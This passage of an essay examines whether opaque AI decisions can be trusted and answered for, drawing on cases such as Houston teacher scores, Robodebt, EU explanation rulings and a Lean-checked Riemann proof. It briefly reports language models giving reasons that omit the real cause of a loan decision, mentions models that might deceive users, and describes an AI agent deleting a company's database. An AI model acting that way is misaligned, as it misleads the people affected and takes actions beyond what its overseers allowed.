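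Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who said we can explain behaviour by physics, by how a thing's parts work together, or by its beliefs and desires. When Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, we are satisfied to hear that she is saving to buy a home, and we don't need an account of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of software should be of a similar kind, and should say, for example, which factors counted most or what would have changed the result. They support a legal right to an explanation, but not a demand to inspect the inside of the model. They criticise a House of Lords committee that was prepared to delay the use of neural networks until someone could explain them thoroughly.

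In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard for software and people. Their first example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, which killed 189 people. Software on the Boeing 737 Max pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor gave the wrong angle. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied on one sensor. It would not have helped to say that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that we can redesign software but not brains, so we are more responsible for how software behaves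 and should demand more of it. The crash shows why people need to know a system's design. But this software followed rules that engineers had written and could read, so the example does not show that people could learn much from the design of a learned model.

Their other example is a network that recognises dogs in photographs. Suppose one of the deciding signals inside it is

x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

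where each x is the colour value of a pixel. No human idea corresponds to this quantity, so nobody can say what the network "believes" about dogs. It may be true that the network would have answered "dog" if one pixel had been blue, but knowing that does not help anyone predict its answer for the next photograph.

The two sides agree that nobody can read a person's reasons off their brain. They disagree about Hill's premises that we can explain a learned model by reasons like those people give, and that we should ask for nothing more.

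The evidence since 2018 is mixed. Language models now give reasons in ordinary words, which the dog network could not do. But Arcuschin and colleagues found that these reasons often left out the fact that had changed a loan decision. In this respect the models resemble people as Zerilli describes them, but that is little reason to rely on the models.

Even if people and models were equally opaque, we would not have to hold both to the same low standard of transparency. A lender can resubmit one application to a model a thousand times with a single fact changed, but a loan officer would soon notice. Günther and Kasirzadeh point out that Zerilli and colleagues want decisions to be as transparent as is reasonably feasible, and for some purposes software can be made more transparent than people. Hill rejects the second premise because AI is opaque in a different way from people. We have long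 experience of how tired or prejudiced people go wrong. An applicant whom one loan officer dislikes may also find a different officer at the next branch, whereas a model used at every branch repeats the same mistake.

People seem to overrate their understanding of one another. The journalist Emma Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think we worry less about human decisions because we wrongly believe we understand them. This may explain why the double standard feels natural, but it could be a reason to ask more of people rather than less of software.

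### A proof that computers checked before people understood it

In November 2026 mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that none of them could yet explain in full. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). This limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of code with no paper.

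The code is in Lean, a language for formal proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, and their sum as 2(m + n). A checker confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, regardless of what the author was trying to do.

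A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that:

- the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis;
- the code compiles, as dozens of people had confirmed;
- the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent programs;
- several separately written checkers accept the proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that further checks at the University of Waterloo showed that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true about as securely as they know anything.

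Mathematicians still had to learn why the Riemann Hypothesis is true. At a minute a line, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 140 years to read the original code. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which would take about eight months at that rate. It passed the same kinds of check. But someone could read every line without seeing the idea behind them. Rubinstein has used AI to help write a guide in the style of ordinary mathematics. The draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's estimate that distilling the ideas will take years. Mathematicians want those ideas because they may help with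 other problems, whereas knowing only that the proof is correct does not.

A readable proof can be less reliable. Torres also describes a 940-page proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI and posted on the same day as Alpöge's. One expert had already been reading it for months, but within about eight hours of its posting, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

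Even with formal checking, people still need to understand what has been proved. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses 722 papers that OpenAI had released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code in around 38 cases does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily assume that the main result had been checked.

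Some business decisions can be partly checked. If software plans a day's deliveries, a clerk can confirm that every parcel is on a van and add up the distances without knowing how the software found the routes. If another program shows that no plan could be shorter than 400 km, a plan of 412 km is at most 3% longer than the shortest possible one.

Most important decisions cannot be checked this way, because a checker needs an exact statement of what counts as correct. The lender could sometimes prove that a higher debt ratio never lowers a model's estimate of risk, which would rule out accepting an applicant at 40% and refusing the same person at 38%. But it cannot prove that this applicant will default, because that depends on future events. It also cannot prove that 8% is the right limit, because that depends on how the lender weighs its losses against the harm of refusing good borrowers.

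### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can sometimes recover understanding from a system that has overtaken them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program.

In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal signals for ideas that strong players could learn. They looked for patterns that separated the lines of play the network chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it and then choose better moves in new positions. They also discarded patterns already typical of human play.

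Four grandmasters then solved a set of puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried a new set. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each set had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle. The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. The result is still encouraging, because the grandmasters learned from examples without anyone putting the ideas into words, much as the Dreyfus brothers thought experts learn.

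Broader evidence comes from the board game Go. Also in 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study of more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, but rose after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. The players also made more new moves, so they were probably not just copying. The researchers judged quality with another Go program, a method that favours players who have studied such programs.

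In 2025 Been Kim, one of Schut's co-authors, and other colleagues proposed that language models should teach people in conversation, adapting to what each person already knows. They accepted that this would work better with a cooperative model than with one that might deceive its user.

Chess players and mathematicians can learn slowly, because the position and the proof stay the same while they study. A lender might learn from its model that some applicants with irregular incomes are safer than its officers thought, and then test the idea on new loans. But by the time it has done so, the model may have decided thousands of applications on grounds that nobody knew.

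### Handling a system as one handles a dog

Soldiers have long worked with dogs without knowing exactly why the dogs behave as they do. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that people who use opaque systems in war or medicine should think of themselves as handlers. An owner may trust a dog more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about the causes of its behaviour. Wood concludes that trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency.

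Under this proposal, handlers would join while developers were still training the system. They would learn what data it uses, watch its mistakes and try to trick it into making more. In the field, they would judge whether conditions were safe for using it, and afterwards help technicians find out what went wrong. If an army buys a finished system, its soldiers miss the stage at which they could have learned most about its faults.

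Wood acknowledges important differences between dogs and machines. A dog may make mistakes because it is frightened, while an AI system may fail because of bad data or enemy interference. A fault can also spread across many networked machines at once. Handlers may also become too attached, and Wood cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

A more basic problem is that a handler can feel familiar with a system without being able to predict it. Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, a handler's intuition deserves trust only if the system gives reliable signs of trouble and the handler gets prompt feedback. Loan officers get little prompt feedback, and what they learn about one version of a model may not hold for the next. Wood calls the proposal a sketch and reports no experiment comparing handlers with ordinary users. The lender could try one part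 of it cheaply by asking its officers to spend a week before the launch inventing applications that the model gets wrong.

### Where a good record is not enough

All these replies work best when people can find out whether a system is reliable. For rare failures, that can take an impractical amount of testing. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that

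true failure rate < 3 ÷ n (approximately)

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show that self-driving cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Nobody could build up such a record for nuclear war, Wiener's example.

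The formula also assumes that future cases will resemble the tests. Suppose the lender tested its model while interest rates were near 2%, and rates then rise to 6%. In the old records, people with variable-rate mortgages may have defaulted less often than others, so the model treats such a mortgage as a sign of lower risk. Someone who knew this could predict trouble as soon as rates began to rise, while a lender that relied on the test results would find out only when borrowers stopped paying.

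Delayed results make this worse. If defaults take three years to show up and developers retrain the model every six months, they will have retrained it six times before the lender knows how well the original version did. The lender can test a new version on old loans, but that raises the problem of changed conditions again.

Even unlimited testing cannot settle the matter when people disagree about the goal. Suppose a court uses a score to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend, and each of two groups has 100 defendants.

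| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Not flagged and reoffend | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Flagged, among those who do not reoffend | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

In both groups, 60% of flagged defendants reoffend, so a flag means the same thing in each. But among people who do not reoffend, those in Group A are three times as likely to have been flagged as those in the other group. Zerilli and colleagues cite research showing that common definitions of fairness also conflict in this way when people make the decisions, and infer that the conflict does not justify stricter transparency for software. But somebody has to choose between the definitions, and the public cannot debate the choice without knowing what the score is designed to achieve and whom its errors affect. Officials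 can disclose both without explaining the model's internal calculations.

### Which decisions need understanding, and for what

The sixth premise is too strong as the critics state it. People can judge a system's general performance without knowing why it made each decision. They can even correct a single decision without knowing the reason for it if they have independent evidence, as the guard with the footage did. They need more understanding when they have to foresee failures that are not in the record, choose the goal, or learn something they can use elsewhere.

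| Decision | What a record or check can establish | What people still need to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery routes | Whether each plan works, before anyone drives it | What makes one plan better than another |
| Marking suspicious spots on a scan | Accuracy on patients like those in the tests | When new equipment or different patients make the tests out of date |
| Personal loans | The default rate, years later, and for refused applicants only if the bank lends to some of them | Which facts affect the estimates, so that staff can foresee failures and find errors |
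| Preventing a reactor accident | Performance in ordinary running and in simulations | How the design would behave in accidents that have never happened |
| Detaining a defendant before trial | The accuracy of the forecast | The goal, who bears the errors, and the grounds in the particular case |

A bank could reasonably use an opaque model for loans if it predicted defaults much better than the best readable one, and if the bank monitored it closely and kept lending to some applicants the model rejected. If the two models were about equally accurate, the bank would have little reason to give up the readable model's advantages. Even if the opaque model had a good record, the bank might still owe a refused applicant a reason, because a model that is right about 99 applicants in 100 may be wrong about that one.

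## Who answers for a decision nobody can explain

A bank may owe a refused applicant a reason that nobody on its staff can give. The critics' seventh premise is that people cannot answer for a decision they cannot explain. Weizenbaum put this most strongly in 1972, when he wrote that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says". His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read the text and dispute its author's values, which nobody could do with the Pentagon's systems.

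Later in the same article, Weizenbaum wrote that computer scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for their actions and the consequences. He described a programming error that destroyed 117 weather balloons at once in September 1971, and called it thoroughly immoral for people to excuse their work by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't. The two passages are consistent only if the earlier one describes how people behave and the later one describes what they owe. On that reading, officials who rely on a machine may stop feeling responsible for its decisions, but they are still responsible.

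The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* also distinguishes responsibility from liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, and notes that people often confuse the two. An insurer can pay for a bad decision without knowing anything about it. Answering for a decision means explaining and justifying it to people entitled to ask, and facing consequences if the justification fails.

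### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained why, when computers cause harm, it is so easy for nobody to step forward. She held that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting wrongly, and she identified four barriers that hide the cause, the fault or the person:

- many hands: so many people and companies contribute to a system that no one of them clearly caused the harm;
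- bugs: programmers treat errors as a natural hazard of software, so an error no longer looks like anyone's fault;
- the computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine and stop looking for the person behind it;
- ownership without liability: companies own and sell software while their terms of service deny responsibility for what it does.

Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, applies these barriers to a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The manufacturer had reused software from an older machine but left out the separate hardware that blocked such overdoses, so somebody else's later decision made a programmer's old mistake deadly.

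In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Nissenbaum, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues argue that machine learning strengthens all four barriers. A lender may build its credit model with one company's data, another's software and a model already trained by a third. Errors are also easier to excuse. If developers promise that a program for detecting skin cancer will be 94% accurate and it misjudges 600 of 10,000 patients, they can call every one of those mistakes expected.

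That excuse covers only the individual mistakes. Nobody may be at fault for a particular one of the 600, but somebody decided that 6% was acceptable and that the program could be used without a second test. Those people can try to defend their decision, and they may fail. Cooper and colleagues likewise regard tracing harm back through the many people involved as a technical problem that people can solve.

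### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for a machine's decision. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer controls how a machine works, and passes that control to the user through a manual that describes what the machine will do. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode.

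Learning machines break this arrangement because they change their own rules while in use. Matthias imagined a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, costing the company a lot of money. The building's managers did not tell the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had altered its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concluded that nobody had enough control to take responsibility, and called this the responsibility gap. He thought society had to either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap.

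But people can be responsible for a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular instance. Dog owners, for example, can be responsible for a bite without having known whom their dog would bite. The lift's manufacturer knew that the machine learned by trial and error, and Matthias himself stressed that such learning makes errors unavoidable. An engineer could have added a rule that no call may wait longer than five minutes, whatever the lift had learned. The manufacturer can answer for the decision to leave that rule out.

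Medsker and Virmani (2026) make this reply in general terms in *The accountability vacuum*. They argue that when an AI agent deletes a company's database, a person defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use, and that calling the agent autonomous draws attention away from those choices. "Autonomous" can mean running without step-by-step instructions or choosing one's own moral principles, and only beings that choose their own moral principles can take the blame.

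The reply supports holding people answerable more than it supports blaming them. It may be unfair to condemn anyone for an accident that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, and Matthias observed that society often shares the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. But an organization that chose to delegate can still have to explain its choice and compensate the people it harmed. Medsker and Virmani also acknowledge that responsibility is hard to assign in practice when many people contributed, the system acted faster than anyone could intervene, and the law has gaps. Matthias now seems to want powerful companies to answer, since he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

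### Danaher on rule by algorithm

Governments can force people to obey, so they may owe more explanation than a lift manufacturer does. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part in them. Danaher argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to participate in and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy, which gives an authority the right to make binding decisions.

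Danaher distinguished this concern from the more familiar one about governments collecting data in secret. People could consent to every use of their data and still be unable to follow the decisions made with it. He gave the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any shelf with space, so books may sit next to kitchen equipment. Workers know the purpose of the arrangement and can see that it is efficient, but they cannot find anything without the software's directions.

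Danaher thought this level of understanding would not be enough for a tax authority. Citizens should be able to examine the factors that lead the software to select someone for an audit, though they need not follow every calculation. This standard is reasonable, but some human institutions would fail it too, since tax inspectors do not usually publish what makes them suspicious. Danaher declined to recommend dismantling these systems, because they can catch more tax evaders and may be less biased than officials. He expected that keeping these benefits without losing understanding would be difficult.

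### A score that Houston's teachers could not check

Between 2011 and 2015 Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with a statistical model owned by SAS, a software company. The model compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the average across Texas. It then calculated

teacher's index = (estimated progress above or below average) ÷ (standard error of the estimate)

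The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. A teacher whose pupils fell 3.98 points short, with a standard error of 2, had an index of −1.99 and was rated "below" average. If the pupils fell 4.02 points short, the index was −2.01 and the teacher was rated "well below" average. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas records that the district's board wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In three successive years, 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of those teachers left.

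SAS treated its code as a trade secret and would not show it to the teachers or the district. The district did not check the scores it received. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher but could not reproduce the scores. The district would not have promptly corrected even a proven mistake. It explained that changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's score.

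The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. The judge compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers fired for drug use after their urine samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers should have been able to test the samples themselves. The judge found that Houston's teachers likewise had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct, and refused to dismiss their claim that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure.

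The teachers lost their other claims, including the claim that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers. The judge thought the Constitution let governments use "blunt tools". So the court would tolerate a poor measure of teaching, but it would not let the district dismiss teachers based on a calculation they could not check.

The ruling let the due-process claim proceed but did not resolve it. The two sides settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement effectively ended the use of such scores to dismiss teachers in Houston, because the district had no contractor able to meet the court's standard.

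The court did not need to understand the model to hold the district to account, and it did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. It reasoned that if secret scores are incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using them. Courts have been more tolerant when a score is only one of several considerations. In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing, provided the score did not determine the sentence.

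### An averaging rule that Australia did not stop

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly totals. From 2015 the government's software divided the yearly total by 26 and compared the result with what people had reported. If the average was higher, the government told them they had been overpaid and demanded the money back.

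Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100. She was entitled to the full $500 in all 13 fortnights without work. But her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight, and at that income the benefit would be

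500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50

The averaging method would therefore give her a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850, although she had reported her income correctly and owed nothing.

The scheme affected more than 500,000 people, and ministers dismissed or ignored warnings about it for almost five years, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The statement came from the party that was in opposition at the time, but the record supports its main point. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. The following year the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt it had raised by averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024).

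The royal commission into the scheme reported in July 2023 that averaging produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, criticised the officials most severely. In passages quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, she found it remarkable how little interest anyone had taken in whether the scheme was legal, and described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its lack of a legal basis. She concluded that a senior official had known the proposal for the scheme was misleading and "chose to stay silent".

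The software did make matters worse. The commission called it extremely rigid because it kept applying the coded rule until a person changed it (iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). But the people in charge could have understood the rule in a minute. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern information that the institution failed to pass on or act on. The commission recommended, for example, that departments attach legal advice to new proposals, and that they either finish draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. It also recommended that senior officials be told about important tribunal decisions and objections from frontline staff.

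The commission also recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear way to have them reviewed, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. Publishing the averaging rule would have helped people who knew the law show that it was illegal. But the scheme's victims and several legal experts had already worked out what was wrong, and nobody with the power to stop the scheme had to listen to them.

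According to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government gave the commission more than 958,000 documents, and a sealed chapter of the commission's report recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution.

Opacity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accountability. For years, Robodebt's officials avoided answering for a rule that anyone could understand, while Houston's school district had to answer in court for a model that neither it nor the judge understood. Opacity still harmed Houston's teachers, who could not show that their own scores were wrong and needed a three-year lawsuit to get a remedy. The casual worker could at least prove her case with old payslips, if she had kept them and somebody was willing to look.

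### What European courts count as an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right that Houston's teachers lacked. When software alone makes an important decision about someone, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", contest the decision and have a human review it. The EU's Court of Justice has recently ruled on who must provide this information and what it must contain.

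The dispute about who owes an explanation concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to. Houston's teachers had been in the same position with the district and SAS.

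The ruling also makes it harder for companies to avoid the law by adding a person who merely signs off on the machine's decision. Wilson and colleagues warn that the GDPR's protections may not apply once a human takes part in a decision, which gives companies a reason to advertise a "human in the loop". After SCHUFA, the protection still applies when a loan officer nearly always follows the score.

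A case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of the agency's automated credit check. On 27 February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

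Our lender could easily meet this standard with its scorecard by listing the points the applicant lost. With the learned model, it could tell the applicant that a debt ratio of 40% would have led to acceptance. But the words "actually applied" could cause trouble for lenders, because the explanations they compute after the fact may not describe what the model did. The court did not say how accurate such an explanation has to be.

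### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on people other than the applicant's lender, and it covers decisions in which a human plays a real part. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk uses, including credit scoring, hiring and decisions about public benefits.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organizations using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions describing its accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires them to design it so that supervisors can understand what it can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. The evidence that people then supervise well is mixed. Article 86 lets someone seriously affected by a decision ask the organization that made it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

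The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them that year. The rules for uses such as credit and hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Article 86 depends on the same list of high-risk uses, so applicants are unlikely to benefit much from it until those rules apply. Medsker and Virmani call the delay a regulatory retreat and note that the European Commission has also withdrawn a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. A separate duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot has applied since August 2026, but this disclosure does not explain the machine's decisions.

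### Reasons in America, safeguards in Britain

People in the United States have no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they have had a strong one for credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons on request, even if it used a model whose decisions it cannot explain.

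The official commentary on the regulations describes one way to find the reasons, which is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who were only just accepted. Suppose those people lose an average of 10 points for missed payments and 35 for their debt ratio, while our applicant lost 40 and 15. The applicant did 30 points worse on missed payments and 20 points better on debt, so the lender would name only the missed payment. It would not have to explain how or why that factor counted. A learned model has no separate points to compare, so the lender has to rely on an attribution method, despite its faults.

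Some states grant broader rights. From 1 January 2027, California will require many businesses that use software to replace human judgement in important decisions to tell people beforehand and, if asked, to explain the software's logic and the outcome. Colorado repealed a 2024 law before it took effect. Its narrower replacement, also due on 1 January 2027, provides for human review, the correction of wrong data and an explanation after an unfavourable decision. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" uses of AI, keep them under human oversight and provide a way to appeal.

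Britain now allows more automation. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organizations use software alone to make most kinds of important decisions about people, with tighter limits where the software uses sensitive data such as health records. Organizations must tell the people affected, let them put their case and contest the decision, and have a person intervene if asked. These safeguards do little to protect people when an organization, like many of the employers mentioned earlier, doesn't realize it is making automated decisions. British courts may consider the two EU rulings but don't have to follow them.

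| Rule | How it works in general | Why this output | Prediction | Disputing the grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the two rulings | Applicant, in outline | Applicant, in outline | Applicant, if the explanation describes what would have changed the result | Applicant, with human review |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (from December 2027) | Staff who use the system | Staff, as far as they can interpret the output | Staff, in part, from known limits and error rates | Staff, who can override it |
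| AI Act, Article 86 | Applicant, for the system's role only | Applicant, for the main elements | Nobody | Nobody directly, though the explanation may support a complaint |
| US credit law | Nobody | Applicant, for the main factors only | Nobody | Applicant can correct facts, with no general right to human review |
| UK law since February 2026 | Applicant, in outline | Applicant, to an extent the law leaves vague | Nobody | Applicant, with human review |

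None of these rules requires anyone to understand a model completely. They also contradict the inference in the critics' seventh premise, because an organization that cannot explain its decision must still answer for it. Under American credit law, as in Houston, being unable to give reasons counts against whoever chose to use the system.

### Whether accuracy can make an authority legitimate

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that laws like these are justified by legitimacy rather than accuracy. Abiri means legitimacy in the sociological sense, a widespread belief among the people subject to a power that others exercise it rightfully. People form that belief partly from the reasons they receive. If they cannot tell why a system acted, even its correct decisions look arbitrary to them, which weakens its authority however well it performs. If the laws were justified only as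 a way of catching errors, a sufficiently accurate system would need them less.

The evidence comes mainly from research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities listen to them, treat them with respect and explain themselves. Abiri also points to social media companies, which gave billions of people new ways to speak but still faced widespread anger over what right they had to govern speech.

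Under Abiri's proposal, an authority would not have to explain every output. It could publish stable principles about what its system is for and what it will not do, send people a short letter giving its reasons when the stakes are high, and let them have a decision reconsidered. It should also make its rules in institutions that the public already recognises, such as legislatures, because a company that offers fair appeals can still face the question of who gave it the right to decide.

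The most direct objection comes from people who judge a procedure by its results. Danaher calls the extreme version of this view pure instrumentalism. If an opaque system sends benefits to the right people more often than officials do, its defenders can say that it treats citizens better than a process whose reasons are clear but often wrong. An explanation does little for a family that goes without food because of a mistake. Danaher rejects the extreme version because it could justify cruelty to witnesses if cruelty produced more accurate verdicts. He thinks both results and procedures matter, so a large gain in accuracy could still outweigh some loss of understanding.

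Abiri's definition has a different weakness. If legitimacy is only a belief, an authority can gain it by persuading people, whether or not it deserves their trust. Abiri cites a study in which respondents in China regarded policies as more legitimate when the government followed legal forms, even when the policy was censorship of online speech. A fluent explanation that left out the real reason for a refusal might reassure an applicant as much as a true one. Abiri warns against this as "legitimacy-washing", but the warning relies on a standard other than public belief. Opacity damages legitimacy more seriously when it prevents people from finding out that their trust is misplaced.
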